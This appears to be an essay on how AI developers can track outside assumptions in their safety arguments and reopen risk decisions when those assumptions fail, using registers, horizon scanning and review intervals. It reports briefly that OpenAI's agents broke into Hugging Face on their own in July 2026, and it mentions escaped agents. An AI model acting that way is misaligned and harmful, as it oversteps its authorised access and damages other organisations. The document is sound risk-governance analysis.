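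| Criminal tools | Unskilled criminals have no tool that runs most of an attack | Help with single steps adds little for them | Google, February 2026: one advertisement, no known use |
| Defences | Organisations repair listed flaws about as fast as in 2025 | Help with known flaws has a limited effect | Verizon, May 2026: a median of 43 days |
| Actor population | About 95 ransomware groups are active | Our estimate of attempts per year | Count for 2024 |

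| Row | Warning sign | Threshold | Owner | Next check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Epoch AI's cyber index | One passes our previous model | Head of model testing | Monthly | Test it and redo the comparison |
| Laboratory services | No published series; our own survey of providers | One accepts an individual for under $10,000 | Biosecurity lead | January 2027 | Re-examine how long filters must hold |
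| Criminal tools | Warnings from police and from Google | Official warning of use by unskilled criminals | Threat intelligence lead | Every two weeks | Re-estimate uplift for each skill group |
| Defences | Verizon's yearly report | Median above 60 days | Security lead | May 2027 | Recalculate the chance of breaking in |
| Actor population | Security firms' counts of active groups | More than 140 | Threat intelligence lead | January 2027 | Recalculate attempts |

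The assumption in the row on criminal tools is already false. The FBI's warning of 13 November described such a tool, in use since at least August. If a developer had written the row in February, it would have been true for about six months, then false for about three before the warning. Google and the police publish such findings irregularly, when they have a case to report, so a month without reports doesn't mean that the assumption still holds.

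The open-weight row is the easiest to watch, because outsiders test the leading models within weeks or months of their release. The row on defences has a good data series, but it is published too rarely. Between reports, the owner could count the software flaws that CISA adds to its public list of flaws under attack. That count measures defenders' workload but not how much of it they complete.

The actor count is published but ambiguous. If police break up one large ransomware group and its members form four small ones, the count rises by three even if the number of criminals falls. A second sign is the number of victims that groups name on their own websites. It has the weakness the RAND team warned about, because criminals choose what to post and can exaggerate.

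Nobody appears to publish a regular series on the price and openness of laboratory services, or on how many people want a biological weapon. A developer can create the laboratory series by asking the few commercial providers the same questions every quarter, but it can't survey would-be attackers. Intelligence agencies may have estimates of their number. Otherwise, the accurate register entry is that no warning sign exists, and by the RAND team's test a developer in that position should hedge now.

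### Where to set a threshold

A developer with a risk estimate can work out its thresholds from how far the estimate is below its limit. In the ransomware example, where criminals succeed 0.25 times a year without AI, a model that raises the chance of breaking in from 0.2 to 0.32 adds 0.15 successes a year. If the developer's limit on added successes is 0.25 a year, any one outside factor, such as the number of attempts, can grow by a factor of 1.67 (0.25 ÷ 0.15) before the added successes exceed the limit. The threshold should be below 1.67 so that the warning comes before the limit is reached.

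Separate thresholds can still miss a combined change. If attempts rise by 30% and the chance of reaching the backups also rises by 30%, neither comes near the 1.67 threshold, but the model's marginal risk is multiplied by 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 and exceeds the limit. The register therefore also needs a row for the total, which somebody recalculates whenever any other row changes noticeably.

One bad event seldom refutes an estimate. Koopman and Kane make this point about a car fleet whose safety case allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres, since a particular crash may be the one expected. Similarly, if a developer expects 0.25 successful attacks a year and they occur independently, there is a 22% chance of at least one in any year. The chance of two or more in the same year is only about 2.6%, so a second attack within the year is a much stronger reason to doubt the estimate.

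Warning signs also give false alarms. Suppose an assumption has a 10% chance of failing in a year, and its warning sign appears in 80% of the years when it fails and in 10% of the others. In 100 such years, the sign would appear 8 times with a failure and 9 times without one, so an alarm would be right only 47% of the time. If a second sign with the same error rates also appeared, the probability of a failure would rise to 88%, but only if the two signs were independent, which two news stories about the same Google report are not.

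### Searching for changes that are not on the list

A register covers only the assumptions that somebody thought of. Horizon scanning is a regular, organised search for early signs of change that could matter to a decision. A developer needs it mainly to find assumptions missing from the register.

Scanners gather signals from many sources, such as scientific papers, company announcements, patent filings and interviews with experts. Then they filter out duplicates, rumours and anything that wouldn't matter even if true. They score what remains, usually for how much it would matter and how likely or how soon it is, and pass the results to someone who can act. At a developer, that would be the owner of a row in the register, who should update the row, add a new one, or record why the signal doesn't matter.

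NTI runs scans of this kind on AI in biology. It brings in new experts for each scan, invites earlier participants back for continuity, and has a working group comment on the draft findings. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, reported fast progress but lasting constraints, including poor data and tools that can't extrapolate beyond their training data. The spring edition found the same weakness in new tests, particularly in predictions of how mutations affect viruses. It also found that tools built for a single task still outperform large general biology models on that task. A safety argument that had assumed rapid progress in those areas would have been too pessimistic.

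According to the spring edition, the most consequential recent changes were in policy, including the bill on DNA screening and disruption to American research funding. A team that scanned only for new AI tools would have missed them. Teran adds that the technical advances look incremental individually but are significant together, so separate thresholds could miss their combined effect.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, scored risks more systematically in 2025. Their Global Risk Index rated 57 of the most advanced AI tools for biology, such as those that design proteins or predict mutations. It flagged nearly half of them, 13 as Red (high concern) and 15 as Amber (someone should look at them case by case). *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes these tools as a different threat from language models. A register whose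 only row on models covers chatbots would leave them out.

The index is a snapshot, as its makers acknowledge. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* calls existing assessments mostly static and describes a replacement that RAND is building. Automated web searches would eventually find new tools in near-real time, a specialised language model would sort them by their technical descriptions, and experts would review those that looked worrying. The public would see summaries, and trusted governments would see the details. Developers of biology tools would also get a calculator for rating their own risk, which RAND stresses is not a safety certificate. If it works, the observatory could provide published warning signs where few exist now, but its value will depend on how many dangerous tools the automated sorting wrongly discards.

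### How well scanning has worked

NTI's scans are too recent for anyone to have checked them against events. The best follow-up of a scan comes from conservation, where a group led by the ecologist William Sutherland listed 15 emerging issues in 2009 and reviewed them ten years later. The group judged that five had become widely important, including microplastic pollution, while six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. That is a respectable record for a list meant to contain little-known issues. But the group assessed its own list, and a review of those 15 issues can't show which important developments the scanners missed.

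Finding a signal also doesn't mean anyone will act on it. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network searches news reports from around the world for signs of outbreaks. At the end of December 2019, its analysts picked up reports of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan and passed them on within the government. But the network issued no international alerts, one of its main ways of warning others, between May 2019 and August 2020, because managers had begun to require senior approval for them.

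In its 2017 National Risk Register, the British government listed emerging infectious diseases alongside pandemic flu, and suggested that an outbreak of an emerging disease might cause up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. A developer can also underestimate a risk it has listed, by recording an assumption accurately but rating the consequences of its failure as minor, and then checking it only once a year.

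### How registers go wrong

Vague entries are the most common fault in a register, and the easiest to correct. Almost any news is consistent with an entry such as "Attackers remain relatively unsophisticated". A number with a range, as the British template recommends, is better. A simple way to test an entry is to show two people the same news and ask whether the threshold has been crossed. If they disagree, the entry needs rewriting.

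Indicators can also stop measuring what they once did, for example when a hacking test becomes too easy for new models or when attackers move to another company's model. The remedies are to pair each indicator with a second one from a different source, and to set an expiry date for the indicator as well as for the data.

The register's length is harder to manage. Dewar and colleagues say there is no firm limit on the number of assumptions, but that 2,000 is clearly too many. They suggest ranking entries by importance multiplied by the probability of failure, and dropping the lowest only when the list has become unmanageable. In their own example, American plans long assumed that the Army would have large forces in Europe. Planners would not have considered the disappearance of the Soviet threat the most likely way for that to change, so an analyst trimming the list might have cut that possibility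 before it happened. The RAND team therefore want senior managers to approve any cuts. It seems safer still to keep every entry on file and shorten only the list that people review each month.

Managers may leave some assumptions out of the register because they are embarrassing to state. The Army's doctrine relied on the assumption that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years, which nobody was likely to question in an Army document. The RAND team call such assumptions suppressed and advise reviewing them occasionally, in private if necessary. An AI company's suppressed assumptions might be that its government would respond competently to an outbreak, or that a partner it depends on screens its customers properly.

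Companies have good reason to keep a detailed register secret, since attackers could learn from it which defences a company considers weakest. But outsiders can't notice that an entry is out of date if they never see it, and the company's own staff may not hear of a weakness that somebody else is hiding, as with the PHP flaw. RAND's plan for two levels of access is one compromise. A developer could similarly publish the register's statements, dates and next checks, and show the thresholds and evidence only to a regulator or an outside reviewer.

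No register will be complete. Before July 2026, one built around human attackers would have had no entry for OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face on their own. Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators of such gaps, called meta-SPIs. One counts the times harm occurred although no warning sign had changed. Each case shows that the set of signs is incomplete, and the engineers then add to it. This is tolerable for minor frauds but not for a pandemic, because the register improves only after someone has been harmed.

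For the worst cases, the better protection is a safeguard that works whatever has gone wrong, such as the ability to withdraw a model or restrict it to verified users within a day. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses that safeguard, so it has more reason than other developers to look for missing assumptions before release.

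## When a changed assumption should reopen a decision

A developer can learn from its register that an assumption has failed, but somebody still has to review the decision that relied on it. The developer can schedule these reviews on fixed dates, commit to one whenever a certain kind of event happens, or monitor figures continuously and start a review when any figure crosses its threshold.

Reviews on fixed dates don't depend on anyone noticing a change first. But a change can go unseen until the next review, and the findings are often old when they appear. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered the company's models as of 15 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out 113 days after that, on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed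 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A review triggered by an event can start the same day, but only if somebody listed the event in advance or recognises that it matters. Gradual changes often have no single event to trigger a review. For example, the typical time to repair a listed software flaw rose gradually from 32 to 43 days.

Continuous monitoring would detect a drift like that if someone publishes the figure often enough. It misses anything nobody measures, such as the number of people who want a biological weapon. A developer therefore also needs reviews on fixed dates, mainly to look for what its monitoring and its list of events have left out.

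### How long a failure stays hidden

A simple model shows how much the interval between checks matters. Suppose an assumption fails at a steady rate, once in 12 months on average. Then

chance that it has failed within t months = 1 − e^(−t/12)

The chance that the assumption has failed by the next check is 39% if the developer checks every 6 months and 8% if it checks every month.

Monthly checks shorten the time during which the developer relies on a false assumption, though they don't make the assumption last longer. In this model, a failure stays hidden for a little over three months on average with half-yearly checks, and for about two weeks with monthly ones. If the developer corrects its argument at every check, it relies on a false assumption about 21% of the time with half-yearly checks and 4% with monthly ones.

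Old data adds to the delay. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the facts in it can already be 30 days old when it comes out. They could be seven months old just before the next report, and by then there would be a 44% chance that the assumption in the model had failed.

The 12-month figure is invented, and the steady rate is a simplification. A steady rate implies that an assumption that has held for a year is no more likely to fail next month than a new one, but some real assumptions last for a fairly predictable time. If open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, a claim that a closed model is the only one with a certain hacking skill will probably fail in that period. A developer should then check the claim in the third month and every few weeks afterwards.

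### When assumptions fail together

Most safety arguments depend on several assumptions about things outside the model. Suppose there are five, each failing once in 24 months on average. Each has a 22% chance of failing within 6 months. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails in that time is 71%.

But outside changes often share a cause, such as the release of a strong open-weight model. The table compares three cases in which each assumption, taken alone, is equally reliable.

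| How the five assumptions fail | Chance that at least one fails within 6 months | Chance that all five fail within 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 71% | 0.05% |
| Half of each one's failure rate comes from a shared cause | 53% | 12% |
| Always together | 22% | 22% |

Shared causes can help or hurt a safety argument, depending on how it uses the assumptions. If the argument needs all five to be true, it breaks as soon as one fails, so shared causes make it last longer. If the assumptions describe five defences and any one would be enough, the argument breaks only when all five fail. A shared cause behind half of the failure rate makes the failure of all five more than 200 times as likely.

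When assumptions share a cause of failure, finding that one has failed makes it more likely that the others have too. Suppose the shared cause accounts for half of each assumption's failure rate. If a developer finds that one assumption has failed in the past six months, the chance that any particular one of the others has also failed is 59%, compared with 22% if they were independent. The developer should check the linked assumptions the same day instead of waiting for their scheduled reviews.

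### What present rules would trigger

Few of the existing rules would make a developer review a decision because the world had changed and its model had not.

| Rule | Regular review | Review after an outside change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Every 3 to 6 months | Not required before the next report |
| EU code of practice | Every 6 months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Required if the change materially undermines the case for the model |
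| California's SB 53 | Every year, for the developer's framework | Depends on the triggers the developer has chosen |

Anthropic promises to analyse a model's risks between scheduled reports in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case it has 30 days to publish the analysis. Both situations concern Anthropic's own models, so if DNA firms stopped screening orders, the policy would not require a new analysis until the next scheduled report, although Anthropic could choose to do one.

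Under the policy, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's progress could end the promise without any change in Anthropic's own model.

The EU code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the bloc's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why the risks are acceptable. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the developer has to update the report and repeat the full risk assessment. A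 change outside the model can also require an update even if the developer didn't list it, for example if an incident involving a similar model or another development suggests that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

The code still gives the developer a lot of discretion. The developer writes its own list of conditions, and after an outside change it only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". The code also waives the half-yearly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same. So when only outside conditions have changed, the developer can skip the one review that doesn't depend on anybody noticing a change. A better waiver would apply only if the developer had also checked that the listed outside conditions still held.

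An outside change can remove a duty under the code more easily than it can add one. For example, a developer doesn't have to follow the code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model's abilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. The exemption doesn't define "inferior" for a model that is weaker overall but stronger in biology.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, has a simpler trigger. The template's imaginary developer repeats its full assessment whenever its decision about acceptable risk, or that decision's "underlying assumptions", materially changes. METR doesn't offer the template as a recommendation, but a company that adopted this wording would commit itself to reviewing its decision when an outside assumption failed.

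California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. Developers must also describe what would trigger an update, so a change outside the model triggers one if they have chosen to include it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form from sources other than AI models, which means a rival's chatbot doesn't qualify as a source. A new textbook containing the same information could therefore take a risk outside the definition.

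New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to review their safety plans every year to account for changes in their models' abilities and in industry practice. The state has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

OpenAI began moving towards safety cases for training in September 2026, while still working on the framework for them. If each case states its assumptions, OpenAI could reopen it when one of them fails. Conditions outside the model matter even before release because the harm an escaped agent can do depends partly on how well other companies protect themselves, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed.

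Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a stricter law. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it would require companies to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would let regulators block a release. These assessments also depend on what the developer does next, so the law would need a further provision for models already on sale when the world around them changes.

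### Choosing a response

A developer that reopens a decision may end up keeping it. It first has to work out whether the failed assumption has changed the risk its model adds or only the total risk. In the ransomware example, the model added four times as much risk once backups became easier to reach, so changing its safeguards could help. If criminals had instead switched to attacks the model couldn't help with, the total risk might have risen just as much, but the developer could have done little except warn people.

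The quickest response is usually to tighten a safeguard. In the example, the model now adds 1.0 successful attacks a year, and the limit is 0.25. To get back to the limit, a filter would have to block the model's help in 75 of the 100 attempts. A developer that has already prepared such a filter can finish the analysis while the filter is running.

If no filter is that good, the developer can limit the model to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, or hold back its next model. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies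 that govern it.

Mathur reports that no incident prompted Anthropic's earlier delay in training its next model, but that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many of those issues had presumably been there for some time, but AI tools had made them much easier to find, for attackers as well as for Anthropic. The delay is therefore a plausible example of a company responding to a change in what attackers can do, even though no trigger in its policy required it to do so.

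Withdrawing a model is the strongest response, but it also takes the model away from defenders and ordinary customers. The EU code includes withdrawal and recall among the steps a developer should take as necessary. It also requires appropriate measures when the risk is still acceptable but will foreseeably soon become unacceptable, so a developer that expects an assumption to fail next month can't simply wait.

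Warning the authorities matters most when the fix has to come from outside the company. If its models reach its threshold for novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, recommend ways to detect and respond to them early, and share this with policymakers. The EU code gives developers 2 to 15 days to report serious incidents involving their models. If an assumption about conditions outside the model fails before anyone is harmed, the AI Office may hear about it only through an updated model report, which is due within five business days after the developer confirms the update.

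A developer can also relax a safeguard when the world becomes safer, but it should do so more slowly than it tightens one. An unnecessary filter inconveniences some biologists until it is removed, but the developer can't take back help that a model gives an attacker during a mistaken relaxation. A sensible rule would let one person on duty tighten a safeguard at once and require a second, independent approval to loosen it. Anthropic similarly requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report when an argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

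### When the weights are already public

The developer of an open-weight model can still change the copy it runs on its own servers. It can also stop offering the download and ask other websites to do the same, which slows the spread to new users. These steps don't affect the copies that people already have, and a new licence would restrict only people who comply with it.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can respond to a changed assumption mostly by helping other people. It knows the model well and can tell DNA firms, software maintainers or health authorities which kinds of misuse have become more likely. It can also decide against publishing the weights of a stronger successor. The EU code doesn't require protection against theft after the weights are public, but its rule on updating reports makes no exception for open-weight models. A developer may therefore have to reassess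 a model that it can no longer alter, and the new assessment would still be useful to the authorities and to whoever decides on the next release.

These limits make it much more important to consider, before release, how long each assumption will hold. If people use an open-weight model for three years, an assumption that fails on average once every 12 months has a 95% chance of failing in that time. To have a 90% chance of lasting the three years, it would need an average life of about 28 years. Few claims about rival models, criminal tools or the price of laboratory services could meet that standard, so a safety argument for published weights has to rely mainly on what the model can't do even after a capable attacker has modified it.

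### What reviews cost

The main objection to frequent review is that it takes more effort than the harm it prevents would justify. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. Its first policy required a full evaluation every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one three days late. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining in its record of policy updates that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The shorter interval had also left its teams less time to improve their methods. Industry critics of a draft of the EU code objected that half-yearly assessments would divert safety engineers into writing redundant documents. Under the final code, developers should reassess their whole framework at least every 12 months.

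The objection applies to full reassessments, which can take weeks. Looking up a published figure and comparing it with a threshold takes about an hour, so a developer can do that often and carry out full reassessments rarely.

A rough calculation shows by how much. Let c be the cost of a check, h the cost of relying on a false assumption for a month, λ the number of times a month that the assumption fails on average, and T the number of months between checks. A failure stays hidden for about T/2 months, so

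cost per month ≈ c/T + λ × h × T/2

The combined cost of checking an assumption and of relying on it after it has failed is lowest when the time between checks is T = √(2c/(λh)), where c is the cost of a check, λ is the rate at which the assumption fails, and h is the monthly cost of relying on it after it fails. Suppose the assumption fails once in 12 months and h is $240,000. A $10,000 check is then worth doing every month, and a $360,000 full review is worth doing every six months.

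These figures are invented, and nobody knows h for something like a biological attack. But because of the square root, the interval isn't very sensitive to errors. If the true h were four times as high, the best interval would be half as long. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which could set off unnecessary full reviews. A developer can avoid some of these reviews by first confirming an alarm with a second source, and can tighten a safeguard in the meantime if the possible harm is severe.

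Promising too many reviews also has a downside. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about a company's constraints is better than making commitments that nobody will follow. If a monthly review turned into re-signing last month's document, it would give outsiders false confidence.

### Facts that no developer owns

Many developers rely on the same outside facts, which none of them controls. If ten developers each surveyed the same few cloud laboratories, they would do the same work ten times, and each would have a stake in the answer. GovAI considers Anthropic's Risk Reports valuable for transparency but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. METR had already seen a private version of the August report and other unpublished data when it expressed doubt about the early-warning threshold, so an outsider can reach a different conclusion even with much of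 the company's own evidence.

It would be cheaper for a public body to measure each fact once and publish the result. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI already do this for the gap between open-weight and closed models. Public bodies can't do the whole job, because only the developer knows which facts its argument depends on and how much each can change before the argument fails.

The EU code contains most of what a shared system would need. The AI Office receives each developer's list of conditions that would undermine its case. Developers must also tell the office when their models materially change the risks in the field, for example through a training technique that makes it much easier to spread training across many sites. When identifying risks, they must consider any relevant information the office sends them. The office could therefore learn of a change from one developer, compare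 it with the other developers' lists, and alert those whose arguments it affects.

It is doubtful that the office has the staff to do this. When the code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter wrote that the office's staff were exceptional but few, and constantly faced urgent deadlines. They warned that it was "nobody's job" there to scan the frontier of AI development and think about what it meant for the office's work. They recommended a foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 people.

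They also expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 developers, so comparing the lists would not take many people. It would be harder to find out that a laboratory service had started accepting customers without checking them. Health agencies, export-control officials and the police are more likely than AI specialists to hear of it first, but they would need to know that a developer's safety argument depends on those checks.
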